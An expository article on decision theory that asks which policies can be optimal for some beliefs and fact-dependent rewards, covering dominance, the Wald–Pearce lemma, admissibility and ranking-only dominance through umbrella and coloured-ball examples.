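# Which policies can be optimal when rewards depend on unknown facts

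## Policies, facts and rewards

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. The usual method is to start from what the agent wants and believes, and work out the best thing to do. It is also possible to start from a way of behaving (a policy) and ask whether any combination of wants and beliefs would make it the best one available. Economists do this when they ask whether a firm's investment record is consistent with rational choice. Machine learning researchers do it in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Some policies are not optimal under any of the wants and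 beliefs being considered, and which policies these are depends on how widely the wants and beliefs are allowed to vary.

### An umbrella and a chance of rain

A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella before she knows whether it will rain. The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The three possible outcomes are that she stays dry but carries an umbrella, stays dry with her hands free, or gets wet. The *fact*, which decision theorists call the state of the world, is whether it rains. She does not know it when she first chooses, and her reward may depend on it. Her *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, assigns each outcome a number, here 5, 10 and 0 respectively. Her *belief* assigns a probability to each possible fact.

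A *policy* is a full plan of what to do after every possible series of observations. The walker has no forecast yet, so her only policies are to take the umbrella or to leave it. Taking it yields 5 in rain or dry weather, while leaving it yields 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather. A policy's *payoff vector* lists its expected reward under each possible fact, so the two vectors are (5, 5) and (0, 10). To value a policy under a belief, we weight each entry by the probability of that fact and add the results. If she gives rain a probability of 60%, taking the umbrella is optimal because it is worth 5, while leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Leaving it is optimal if she gives rain a probability below 50%, and the two policies tie at exactly 50%.

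Changing the rewards can change which choice is better even when the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second function, with 4 for dry and encumbered, 8 for dry and free and 2 for wet. At the same 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. She should take it only if the chance of rain exceeds two thirds.

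In both versions the weather matters only because it determines which outcome she gets. The value of a *fact-dependent reward* depends on both the outcome and the fact. Suppose the walker is meeting a friend who never carries an umbrella. Arriving dry and encumbered might then be worth 7 to her if it rains and still only 5 if it does not, which makes the payoff vector (7, 5). Splitting that outcome into two finer ones would give the same numbers, so the choice of description matters only when there are limits on which reward functions are allowed. The economists de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, let the reward depend on everything the agent does and on the fact, with no further restriction on its form.

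The unknown fact can also be the reward function itself. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that their facts can index a class of utility functions, which the agent may learn about over time. Suppose the walker is packing for her sister, knows that the chance of rain is 60%, and does not know which of the two reward functions is her sister's. Each payoff vector now has one entry for each reward function instead of one for each kind of weather. The vector is (5, 4) for taking the umbrella and (4, 4.4) for leaving it. Taking it is better if the probability that the first function is her sister's is above 2/7.

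That threshold depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A utility function has no natural unit, and multiplying all its values by ten does not change how it ranks policies. But multiplying the second function by ten changes the vectors to (5, 40) and (4, 44), which moves the threshold from 2/7 to 4/5. Weighing possible reward functions against each other therefore requires a common scale. Two policies can still be compared one fact at a time without one, because rescaling an entry for every policy does not change their order in that entry.

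### Better whatever the fact

Comparisons of this second kind are called dominance. V(π, f) is the expected reward of policy π when the fact is f. A *mixture* is a policy that picks among other policies at random with fixed probabilities, and its payoff vector is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

A policy π is *strictly dominated* if a single alternative m, possibly a mixture, has V(m, f) > V(π, f) for every fact f. It is *weakly dominated* if a single alternative m has V(m, f) ≥ V(π, f) for every f, with strict inequality for at least one. A policy is *admissible* if it is not weakly dominated. Every strictly dominated policy is also weakly dominated, and therefore inadmissible.

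Suppose the walker has her original rewards but also owns a thin jacket and a second, heavier umbrella. The numbers for these two items are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Rain | Dry | Expected reward at 60% rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Toss a fair coin between those two | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Wear the thin jacket | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
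| Take the heavy umbrella | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

Neither the umbrella nor bare hands dominates the jacket, because the jacket beats the umbrella in dry weather and beats bare hands in the rain. But the fair coin toss between them dominates it, with 2.5 against 2 in the rain and 7.5 against 6 in dry weather. Any mixture that takes the umbrella with a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.8 also beats the jacket in both kinds of weather. Comparing the jacket only with the two unmixed policies would therefore not show that it is dominated.

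The words "one particular alternative" matter because a policy can be the right choice beforehand even when some other policy is certain to look better afterwards. If the thin jacket is replaced with a good one, worth 4 in the rain and 8 in dry weather, the umbrella beats it in the rain and bare hands beat it when it is dry. But no single policy beats it in both, and neither does any mixture, because the two entries for a mixture of the umbrella and bare hands add up to 10, while the jacket's add up to 12. At a 60% chance of rain, the good jacket is worth 5.6, more than anything in the table.

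The heavy umbrella shows the difference between weak and strict dominance. It keeps the rain off as well as the light one but is a greater nuisance in dry weather, so the light umbrella weakly dominates it. Nothing strictly dominates it, because nothing on the list gives a reward above 5 in the rain. The heavy umbrella is optimal, tied with the light one, if the walker is certain of rain, but not if she gives dry weather any probability.

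### The plan and the actions it produces

Suppose the walker now hears a forecast of "rain" or "fine" that is right 80% of the time whichever weather is coming. If she considers only the light umbrella, she has four policies that don't involve tossing a coin: always take it, always leave it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. Following the forecast yields 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 in the rain and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 in dry weather. Doing the opposite yields 1 in the rain and 6 in dry weather.

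Following the forecast strictly dominates the contrary policy, yet someone who watches the walker leave the house cannot tell which of the two she is using. An *action sequence* is what the agent does on one occasion, as distinct from the plan behind it. This example has only two action sequences, "take" and "leave", and sensible policies produce both. If she sets off with the umbrella, her action is consistent with three of the four policies, including the contrary one. If the forecast had three grades, there would be eight policies but still only two action sequences.

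De Oliveira and Lamba draw the same distinction. In their model, an agent's strategy is a rule that maps signals to actions, and no action may depend on a signal that has not yet arrived. The outside observer sees only the actions. When an agent takes several actions and receives news between them, dominance among action sequences differs enough from dominance among plans that each needs its own definition.

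### Two reward functions that settle nothing

If there are no limits on the reward function, the contrary policy can be optimal for two trivial reasons.

A constant reward function assigns the same number to everything, so every policy has the same expected reward and is therefore optimal. Researchers have known since the beginnings of inverse reinforcement learning that this prevents any simple method from inferring rewards from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with such a reward may behave in any way.

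The other reason is that rewards can be given for doing what the policy does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the construction for a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves step by step through a set of situations, where the probability of each next situation depends on the current one and the agent's action. For any chosen policy, the construction assigns a reward of 0 to each action the policy might take in a given situation and −1 to each action it would never take there. No policy can do better than 0, and the chosen one always gets 0, so it is optimal. If it is deterministic, meaning it never randomizes, it is the only optimal policy.

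For the walker, the construction assigns −1 whenever she takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain or leaves it after a forecast of fine weather. These rewards no longer depend on whether she gets wet. The contrary policy now has the payoff vector (0, 0), always taking the umbrella has (−0.8, −0.2), always leaving it has (−0.2, −0.8), and following the forecast has (−1, −1). The contrary policy, which was strictly dominated under the original rewards, is therefore uniquely optimal under every belief.

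The claim of uniqueness needs a small qualification, because a policy includes instructions for situations that the agent may never reach by following it. As Skalse and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper, changing those instructions affects neither what the agent does nor the reward it receives. If the agent's score is its expected reward from the start, the construction therefore singles out a course of behaviour, and every policy that produces that behaviour is optimal.

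The emptiness also applies only to which policy ranks first. Rewards attached to situations and actions often cannot produce a given ordering of all the policies from worst to best. Skalse and colleagues describe a world with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Those policies have 24 strict orderings, or 12 once a symmetry is set aside, and reward functions can produce only six of the 12.

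### Optimal, or the only optimal policy

A policy is optimal, for a given reward function and belief, when no other policy has a higher expected reward. It is uniquely optimal when every other policy has a lower one. A constant reward makes every policy optimal and none uniquely optimal. A reward that varies can do the same. Suppose the walker's reward is 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, regardless of what she does. All her policies then have the same expected reward. Banning constant rewards would not exclude this function, so it is better to ban what Skalse and colleagues call *trivial* reward functions, which give all the policies under consideration the same value. Even then, a reward that penalizes one silly policy and treats the rest equally would make all the rest optimal.

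Requiring a policy to be uniquely optimal rules out these cases, but it is too strict for many purposes. A mixture of two policies that behave differently can never be uniquely optimal, because its expected reward is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Anyone asking whether a policy could be optimal therefore has to say whether ties count. The heavy umbrella could be optimal only if ties count and the walker is allowed to be certain of rain.

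### What has to be fixed in advance

Whether the question has any content depends mostly on which reward functions are allowed. The reward for doing what the policy does makes the policy optimal because it attaches to the actions themselves. The AI Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* makes the same point about choices made over time. Anyone free to set the rewards at earlier steps can make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its actions enough to outweigh whatever comes later. The post gets a nontrivial result by setting the earlier rewards to zero and making the reward depend only on the final state.

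For the walker, the equivalent is to let the reward depend only on the three outcomes. This is still too loose, since a person who enjoys getting wet and dislikes having her hands free has good reason to do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. If we also require that dry and free is better than dry and encumbered, which is better than wet, then the contrary policy falls short of following the forecast by 0.6 times the difference in reward between two outcomes, whatever the weather, so no belief makes it optimal.

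Whether rewards may depend on the fact is a separate decision, and it can undo the one just made. Suppose she can carry a paper parasol, which is worth 20 on a dry day for its shade and −5 in the rain, which ruins it. Carrying nothing is still worth 10 when it is dry and 0 when it rains. The contrary policy is now to carry the parasol only when the forecast is fine, as people ordinarily do, and its payoff vector is (−1, 18). At even odds of rain it is worth 8.5, against 7.5 for always carrying the parasol, 5 for never carrying it and 4 for carrying it only when the forecast is rain.

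The beliefs an agent may hold must be restricted too, though sometimes less than one might expect. For example, a walker who has no forecast and must give each kind of weather some probability can never justify the heavy umbrella. De Oliveira and Lamba find that if the observer may suppose any signals, including one before the first action, then any two prior beliefs that give every fact some probability justify the same action sequences. In that case the exact probabilities don't matter, only which facts the agent has ruled out. If the agent learns nothing, however, the observer can explain its actions only by its initial belief. De Oliveira and Lamba add that a model with no restrictions on information must have some on preferences, or no behaviour could count against it.

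Which policies are worth considering also depends on when the agent learns the fact. If the chance of rain is 60%, the walker's highest expected payoff in the umbrella example is 5 without a forecast, 6 with the forecast that is right 80% of the time, and 7 with a perfect forecast. Following a perfect forecast has the payoff vector (5, 10), which weakly dominates every other policy she has, including the two that were admissible when she had no forecast.

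All of this assumes that the agent can't affect the fact and that its choice is not evidence about the fact. In Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would decline an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes is better whatever the closed box contains, but declining the open box has higher expected utility for an agent who treats its own choice as evidence of the prediction. An agent can safely rely on dominance only when its choice and the fact are not linked in this way, or when it has grounds for disregarding the link.

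The simplest case is a single bet made before the fact is known, where a classical theorem relates dominance to optimality. The next three cases are estimating an unknown quantity from data, investing in stages as news arrives, and planning when the reward is unknown and the agent learns nothing about it. In the fifth case the agent can ask which reward is right before it acts, in the sixth it can influence which reward it learns, and in the seventh it serves two people who disagree about the facts.

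## A single choice made before the fact is known

A sealed box holds a ball that is either red or blue, and an agent must choose among three options before anyone opens it. Bet A pays 4 if the ball is red, bet B pays 4 if it is blue, and each pays nothing otherwise. Option C pays 1 whatever the colour. The agent learns nothing about the colour before choosing and makes no decisions afterwards, so a policy here is just an action.

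| Option | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability the agent gives to red, then A is worth 4p, B is worth 4(1 − p) and C is worth 1. Neither bet on its own dominates C, because each pays nothing for one of the colours. Yet C is never the best choice, because at least one colour has a probability of 1/2 or more, and the bet on that colour is worth at least 2.

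Which bet is better than C depends on the belief. At p = 0.9, A is worth 3.6 and B only 0.4, and at p = 0.1 these values are reversed. A friend who doesn't know p therefore can't safely advise switching from C to either bet alone, but she can safely advise tossing a fair coin to choose between them, which has an expected reward of 2 for either colour. Any mixture that picks A with a probability strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 also beats C for both colours.

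If C instead pays 3 for either colour, its vector is (3, 3), and it is the best choice for every belief between 1/4 and 3/4. It ties with B at 1/4 and with A at 3/4. No mixture of A and B pays more than 3 for both colours, because its two payoffs add up to only 4. C needs a payoff of at least 2 to be optimal for any belief. At exactly 2, it matches the fair coin toss between A and B and is optimal only at p = 1/2, where all three options tie.

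### The Wald–Pearce lemma

In this table, C has no belief that makes it optimal exactly when a mixture beats it for both colours. The same is true of every problem with finitely many actions and finitely many facts:

*An action is optimal under no belief exactly when some mixture strictly dominates it.*

De Oliveira and Lamba call this the Wald–Pearce lemma, after work by Abraham Wald in 1949 and David Pearce in 1984. Their theorem extends it to agents who act several times.

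The easy direction is that an action a cannot be optimal under any belief if a mixture m strictly dominates it. Because m does better than a whatever the fact is, it has a higher expected reward under any belief. That expected reward is an average over the actions m picks among, so under each belief at least one of those actions must also have a higher expected reward than a.

The other direction needs a theorem from game theory. For every other action x and every fact f, let g(x, f) be the gain from switching from a to x when the fact is f. If the agent switches to a mixture m and holds the belief p, the expected gain is

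G(m, p) = Σ m(x) p(f) g(x, f),

where the sum runs over all the other actions and all the facts. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose a is optimal under no belief. Then for every p there is some action x that gives a positive expected gain. Let w(p) be the largest gain available at p. It is positive everywhere and changes continuously with p, and the set of beliefs is closed and bounded, so w has a smallest value v, which is also positive.

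2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 allows us to swap the order of the two choices. The smallest value, over beliefs, of the best gain an agent can get by responding to the belief equals the largest gain that a single mixture can guarantee against all beliefs. In symbols, min over p of max over m of G(m, p) equals max over m of min over p of G(m, p).

3. So there is a mixture m whose expected gain is at least v under every belief. This includes the beliefs that are certain of one fact. Therefore m does better than a by at least v for every fact, which is strict dominance.

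The second step goes from "for every belief there is a better action" to "there is a mixture that is better for every belief". This kind of inference is usually a fallacy, and here it would fail without mixtures. When C's reward is 1, switching to A gains 3 if the ball is red and loses 1 if it is blue, while switching to B does the reverse, so neither action is better than C for every belief. Choosing between A and B with equal probability gains 1 on average, whichever color the ball is.

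We can also think of the proof as a contest between a critic of C and a defender. The critic picks a mixture to switch to, the defender picks a belief, and the score is the expected gain from switching. If C's reward is c, the critic's best mixture and the defender's best belief are both even, and the score is 2 − c. The critic wins by 1 when C's reward is 1 and loses by 1 when it is 3. The minimax theorem implies that neither side gains by seeing the other's choice first.

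We can therefore show that an action could be optimal by finding one belief under which it is, or rule it out by finding one mixture of actions that does better whatever the fact turns out to be. A linear program can find the mixture with the largest guaranteed gain over the action, and its solution also gives the belief under which the best alternative gains the least.

The lemma has several other proofs. Cheng and Börgers (2023) note in *Dominance and Optimality* that Pearce's own proof used the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games, while Battigalli and co-authors used the minimax theorem in 2016. Cheng and Börgers prove the lemma by drawing a line between two sets, as many textbooks do, but they use a different line.

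### The separating line

The textbook proof starts by plotting each action as a point, with its payoff if the ball is red on the horizontal axis and its payoff if the ball is blue on the vertical axis. A is at (4, 0), B is at (0, 4), and their mixtures fill the straight line between them. If C pays 3, it lies above that line at (3, 3), and the mixtures of all three actions fill the triangle with corners A, B and C.

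Any point that strictly dominates C must lie above it and to its right. That region does not overlap the triangle, so we can draw a straight line through C with the triangle on one side and the region on the other. One such line contains all the points whose coordinates add up to 6. An agent with p = 1/2 values every point on this line equally, because it gives the same weight to a unit of reward under red as to a unit under blue. Changing the agent's belief tilts the line, and C stays optimal until the line touches another corner of the triangle, which happens at B when p = 1/4 and at A when p = 3/4.

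If C's payoff is only 1, it lies below the line from A to B. The region above and to the right of C now contains the part of that line from (1, 3) to (3, 1), so no straight line can separate the region from the available payoffs. The mixtures strictly between those two points strictly dominate C.

Cheng and Börgers borrow their approach from a 1975 paper by Peter Fishburn. The axes now measure the gain from switching from C to A and the gain from switching from C to B, and each belief is a point. When C pays 1, the belief p lies at (4p − 1, 3 − 4p), so the beliefs form a segment from (3, −1), where the agent is certain of red, to (−1, 3), where she is certain of blue. C is optimal when neither gain is positive, so the point must lie in the lower left quarter of the plane or on its edge. The segment misses that quarter, so a line can separate the two. One such line contains the points whose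 coordinates add up to 1, and it gives the two gains equal weight. Those weights are the probabilities in a mixture of A and B that dominates C. When C pays 3, the segment passes through the quarter, and the part inside it consists of the beliefs from 1/4 to 3/4.

So the slope of Fishburn's line gives a mixture rather than a belief, as the slope of the textbook line does. Fishburn's plane has one dimension for each alternative action, however many facts there are. Cheng and Börgers can therefore keep the geometry elementary even when the agent may face infinitely many kinds of situation, if the list of actions is finite. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) notes that if that list is infinite too, an action can be weakly dominated by another, which is weakly dominated by a third, and so on without end.

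### Beliefs that rule nothing out

Suppose the agent is also offered bet D, which pays 4 if the ball is red and 1 if it is blue. D weakly dominates A, which pays 4 and 0, just as the light umbrella weakly dominates the heavy one. But no mixture strictly dominates A, so by the Wald–Pearce lemma, A must be optimal under some belief. The only such belief is p = 1, where A and D tie. At any lower p, D's expected payoff is higher by 1 − p.

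A second version of the lemma excludes this case. In a finite problem, *an action is admissible exactly when it is optimal under some belief with full support*, meaning a belief that gives every fact a positive probability. Cheng and Börgers point out that Pearce's 1984 paper contains both versions for strategies in games.

If a mixture weakly dominates an action, the action is not optimal under any belief with full support. Such a belief gives positive probability to every fact, including one for which the mixture does better than the action. Since the mixture does at least as well for every other fact, its expected reward is strictly higher.

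For the other direction, let a be an admissible action. Consider all the mixtures that do at least as well as a for every fact, and look for the one whose payoffs have the largest total. None can have a larger total than a, since it would then weakly dominate a. So a itself solves the problem, which is a linear program with one constraint for each fact. The duality theorem for linear programs supplies a price λ(f) ≥ 0 for each constraint. We may then drop the constraints and instead reward or charge each mixture at these prices for the amount by which it exceeds or falls short of a. With the right prices, a is still a solution. In other words, a maximizes

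Σ (1 + λ(f)) V(m, f)

over all mixtures m, where V is the expected reward, as before. Every weight in this sum is at least 1. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a belief that rules out no fact, and a is optimal under it.

Suppose the choice being tested is A, and the alternatives are B and C, where C pays 3 for either color. Only A pays 4 for red, so only A satisfies the constraints. Without them C would win, because its payoffs add up to 6 and A's add up to 4. A multiplier of 2 on red and 0 on blue gives red a weight of 3 and blue a weight of 1. A then scores 3 × 4 = 12, and C scores 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. Red has 3 of the 4 units of weight, so the belief is p = 3/4, where A and C tie. If D is also available, the first step of the argument fails, because D satisfies both constraints and its payoffs add up to 5, which is more than A's 4.

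The difference between strict and weak dominance depends on exact ties. If A's reward for red were 3.99, D would strictly dominate it. If the reward were 4.01, A would be admissible, and better than D for an agent who gives red a probability above about 0.99. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) includes a lemma that for generic payoffs (all but an exceptional set of payoff tables), any action that a mixture weakly dominates is also strictly dominated by some mixture. But exact ties are common in practice, because two options often lead to the same outcome for some of the facts, as the two umbrellas do in the rain.

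### Being the only best choice

An action can be admissible without being uniquely optimal under any belief. If D is excluded and C's reward is exactly 2, C is optimal at p = 1/2, a belief with full support, but A and B are equally good there. Cheng and Börgers call such an action *redundant* because a mixture of the other actions gives the same expected reward whatever the fact is. They prove that an action is uniquely optimal under some belief exactly when it is neither weakly dominated nor redundant. If C's reward is 2.1 instead, C is uniquely optimal for values of p strictly between 0.475 and 0.525.

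Unique optimality also determines how many actions the agent needs to keep. Suppose considering each action takes a little effort, and she wants a shortlist that contains a best choice whatever she comes to believe. If no two actions have the same payoff vector, the smallest such list consists of the actions that are uniquely optimal under some belief. Cheng and Börgers build this list by removing, one at a time, any action that a mixture of the remaining ones weakly dominates or matches.

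Suppose the agent's options are A, B, D and a C that pays 2. She can eliminate A because D weakly dominates it, and then C because an even mixture of B and D pays (2, 2.5). Of the remaining two options, she should choose D if p is above 3/7 and B if it is below. Eliminating C before A would leave the same two options.

### Which beliefs are allowed

The lemma assumes that the agent may hold any belief. If the only beliefs allowed are certainty of red and certainty of blue, then A is best under one and B under the other. C is never best, even when its reward is 3 and no mixture dominates it. C would be optimal under a belief between the two certainties, but such beliefs are not allowed here.

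Other restrictions on beliefs cause no trouble. Suppose an observer knows only that p is at least 0.8. Every allowed belief is then a weighted average of 0.8 and 1, so we can treat these two values as the two facts and make a new table showing each action's value at each one. A is worth 3.2 at 0.8 and 4 at 1, while C, when its reward is 3, is worth 3 at both. A strictly dominates C in this new table, so no allowed belief makes C optimal. The method works whenever every weighted average of two allowed beliefs is also allowed.

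Independence is a natural requirement that breaks this condition. Börgers and Li (2018) warn in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* that when an agent faces several other people, the actions that no mixture dominates may differ from those that are optimal under some belief, unless her beliefs about the others can be correlated in any way. An example with invented numbers shows why. Each of two suppliers may or may not deliver. One contract pays 4 if both deliver, a second pays 4 if neither does, and a third pays 2 in either case. All three pay nothing if only one delivers. The agent can also take a sure payment of 1.5.

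If she thinks that both suppliers deliver with probability 1/2 and that neither does with probability 1/2, each contract is worth 2, so the third is optimal along with the others. If she must instead treat the suppliers as independent, the third contract can be as good as each of the other two only if "both" and "neither" are equally likely, which means the two delivery probabilities add up to 1. The probability that both deliver is then at most 1/4, so the third contract is worth at most 1, and the sure payment is better. No independent belief makes the third contract optimal, although no mixture strictly dominates it. The lemma relies on averages of beliefs, and an average of two independent beliefs is generally not independent.

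### Belief and reward scale

When rewards depend on facts, an optimal action does not fully determine the belief that makes it optimal. Suppose C pays 3 and the agent gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue a probability of 0.2. A second agent gives each colour a probability of 1/2, but her rewards are the first agent's multiplied by 1.6 when the ball is red and by 0.4 when it is blue. Each action has the same expected reward for both agents, so the same actions are optimal for both.

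| Option | Original payoffs | Value at 0.8 and 0.2 | Rescaled payoffs | Value at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 3.2 | (6.4, 0) | 3.2 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0.8 | (0, 1.6) | 0.8 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3.0 | (4.8, 1.2) | 3.0 |

The two agents give every option and every mixture the same value, so they always make the same choice. The same construction works for any two beliefs p and q with full support. Multiplying the rewards under each fact f by p(f)/q(f) makes an agent with belief q behave like one with belief p and the original rewards.

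The choice depends on the product of a fact's probability and the scale of rewards under it. An observer who sees an agent choose A over C can conclude that this product is at least three times as large for red as for blue, but can't tell how much of the factor of three comes from the agent's belief and how much from the scale of rewards. A household that buys expensive flood insurance may think a flood is likely, or it may expect to need money much more after one.

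If the observer assumes the scale is the same for both colours, he can conclude that p is at least 3/4. But he can't check this assumption by watching her choose among such bets, because the other explanation fits those choices equally well. He can be more confident about which facts she has ruled out, since multiplying by a positive scale can't turn a probability of zero into a positive one. An agent who is willing to choose A when D is on offer must either give blue no probability or not care about reward when the ball is blue.

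He can apply dominance without resolving the ambiguity, because rescaling the rewards for one colour does not change which option pays more for that colour. Neither does adding 10 to every reward for red while leaving the rewards for blue the same.

In *The comparative statics of dominance*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) identify which more general transformations of the payoffs enlarge the set of undominated actions in every finite problem, and which shrink it, counting an unchanged set as both. Apart from some degenerate cases that turn payoffs into constants, a transformation enlarges the set exactly when it treats each fact separately and is increasing and concave within each, so that equal additions to a payoff matter less as it grows. To shrink the set, it must be increasing and convex within each fact, so that equal additions matter more as the payoff grows. A change of scale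 leaves the set unchanged because its graph is a straight line, which is both concave and convex.

An enlarging transformation must treat each fact separately. If an action's new payoff for red also depended on its original payoff for blue, two actions with equal original payoffs for red could have different new ones. For an agent who has ruled out blue, neither action dominated the other before the transformation, but one would afterwards.

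Cheng and Börgers mention an application in which nothing is uncertain. If the two columns of the table stand for two people instead of two colours, A gives 4 to the first person and nothing to the second. A planner who maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities uses the weights as an agent uses probabilities. Giving the first person four times the weight has the same effect as measuring her utility in units a quarter of the size.

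### When only the ranking is known

The calculations so far have treated an even chance of 4 or nothing as worth 2. That is right if the numbers in the table are rewards, but they might be sums of money. In that case, an observer may know only that the agent prefers 4 to 1 and 1 to nothing.

The original C, which pays 1, was not optimal under any belief, but it can be optimal if the agent has a utility of 0 for receiving nothing, 0.9 for receiving 1 and 1 for receiving 4. The payoff vectors become (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.9, 0.9) for C, and the even mixture of A and B is worth only 0.5 for each colour. C is then the best choice for all beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9.

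C can also be optimal with less extreme utilities. If the worst and best outcomes still have utilities 0 and 1, and receiving 1 has utility c, then C is optimal for beliefs between 1 − c and c. Such beliefs exist exactly when c is at least 1/2. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the money she receives, c equals 1/2, since the square root of 1 is half the square root of 4.

These utilities make the agent risk-averse. Once the colour is fixed, C is a sure payment, while the coin toss between A and B is still a gamble, so risk aversion lowers the value of the coin toss but not of C. Curello and colleagues credit Weinstein and, separately, Battigalli and co-authors with showing in 2016 that applying the same increasing concave transformation to the payoffs for every fact can add actions to the set that no mixture strictly dominates, but never remove any. De Oliveira and Lamba extend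 this to agents who act several times.

Convex transformations have the opposite effect. If the agent prefers a mixture to a sure payment given a particular colour, she still does after becoming less averse to risk, so a mixture that dominated an action before still dominates it. In the version of the table where C pays 3, if utility is the square of the payoff, C is worth 9 and a winning bet 16, and the range of beliefs that support C shrinks from between 1/4 and 3/4 to between 7/16 and 9/16. If utility is the cube, C is worth 27 and the even mixture 32, and no belief supports C.

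Whether a particular mixture dominates an action can therefore depend on utilities that the observer does not know. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, found a condition that uses only the ranking. As Guarino (2023) restates it in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, an action a is dominated in this sense if, for every nonempty set of facts, some single action does at least as well as a for every fact in the set and better for at least one. The better action may differ from one set to the next. An action is optimal for some belief and some utility function with the given ranking exactly when it is not dominated in this sense.

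The original C passes the test. A does better than C for red and B does better for blue, but neither does at least as well as C for both colours. This is consistent with C being optimal when the utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1.

If we replace A with D, which pays 4 for red and 1 for blue, C fails the test. D beats C if we consider only red, and B beats C if we consider only blue. If we consider both colours, D does better than C for red and equally well for blue. We can confirm directly that C is never optimal. An agent who gives red any positive probability prefers D to C, and one who gives it none prefers B to C, whatever her utilities, as long as she prefers 4 to 1 and 1 to nothing.

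No single option strictly dominates C here, since D only ties with it when the ball is blue. Some mixtures of B and D do, but which ones depends on the utilities. If rewards are taken at face value, picking D 90% of the time and B otherwise gives an expected reward of 3.6 for red and 1.3 for blue. With utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, the same mixture only ties with C for red, so the agent has to pick D more often to strictly dominate C. Picking D 95% of the time gives an expected utility of 0.95 for red and 0.905 for blue, compared with 0.9 for C in both cases.

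The general proof that a dominated action has no support follows the same pattern. Suppose the action is optimal for some belief and utility function, and consider the facts to which that belief gives positive probability. By the condition, another action does at least as well for all of these facts and better for one. That other action therefore has a higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the first is optimal.

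Conversely, if no single action weakly dominates a on some set of facts, we can construct utilities and a belief that make a optimal. Choose a number M larger than the number of facts, and make each step up the ranking of outcomes worth 1/M of the step below it. Number the outcomes from the bottom of the ranking, starting at 0. Give each fact in the set a probability proportional to M raised to the number of the outcome that a produces for that fact, and give all other facts a probability of zero. Any alternative that does better than a for some facts in the set must do worse for at least one. Weighted by probability and measured in the same units for every fact, each loss is at least M and each gain is less than M/(M − 1). Fewer than M − 1 facts can bring gains, so the gains total less than M and can't make up for the loss.

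For the original C there are two facts, so M can be 3. Going from nothing to 1 then adds three times as much utility as going from 1 to 4, so C has three quarters of the utility of a winning bet. C produces the same outcome for both colours, so each colour gets probability 0.5. With these probabilities, C has an expected utility of 0.75 and each bet has 0.5.

Börgers's condition lies between strict and weak dominance by a single action. Any action strictly dominated by one alternative fails his test, and any action that fails is weakly dominated by some alternative. Neither converse holds. We have just seen that C fails the test even though neither B nor D strictly dominates it. When D is available, A is weakly dominated but passes, because the agent may be certain that the ball is red, and no action gives a reward above 4 in that case.

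Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, calls Börgers's notion "unary" because it compares one action with the whole table, and ordinary dominance "binary" because it compares one action with one alternative. The adviser in the first example could tell the agent to toss a coin without knowing the agent's belief. If the adviser knows only the ranking, she may be certain that C is a mistake when B and D are available, yet be unable to name one option that is better for every belief or one mixture that is better for every utility function.

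The condition also stays the same if the utilities depend on the colour, as long as they respect the ranking for each colour. The proof that a dominated action has no support compares utilities only within a single fact, so it covers these agents too. C therefore still cannot be optimal when B and D are on offer. It could become optimal only if the ranking itself changed, for example if the agent preferred receiving 1 to receiving 4 when the ball is red.

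## Estimating an unknown quantity from data

The agent with the sealed box now sees a sensor reading, "red" or "blue", before she guesses the ball's colour. The reading is correct 80% of the time whichever colour the ball is. She earns 1 for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. As with the umbrella and the forecast, she has four policies that involve no coin toss. Her *prior* is her belief about the colour before she sees the reading, and p is the probability it gives to red.

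| Policy | Red | Blue | Priors that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | p from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Do the opposite | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Always guess red | 1 | 0 | p of 0.8 or more |
| Always guess blue | 0 | 1 | p of 0.2 or less |

Always guessing red is worth p and always guessing blue is worth 1 − p. Following the signal is worth 0.8 under every prior, and doing the opposite is worth 0.2.

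We get the same answer by considering each reading separately. After the sensor reads "red", Bayes' rule raises the probability of red from p to 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which is at least 1/2 exactly when p is at least 0.2. After it reads "blue", red is the better guess only if p is at least 0.8. No prior makes it optimal to guess the opposite of each reading, because guessing blue after "red" requires p ≤ 0.2 and guessing red after "blue" requires p ≥ 0.8.

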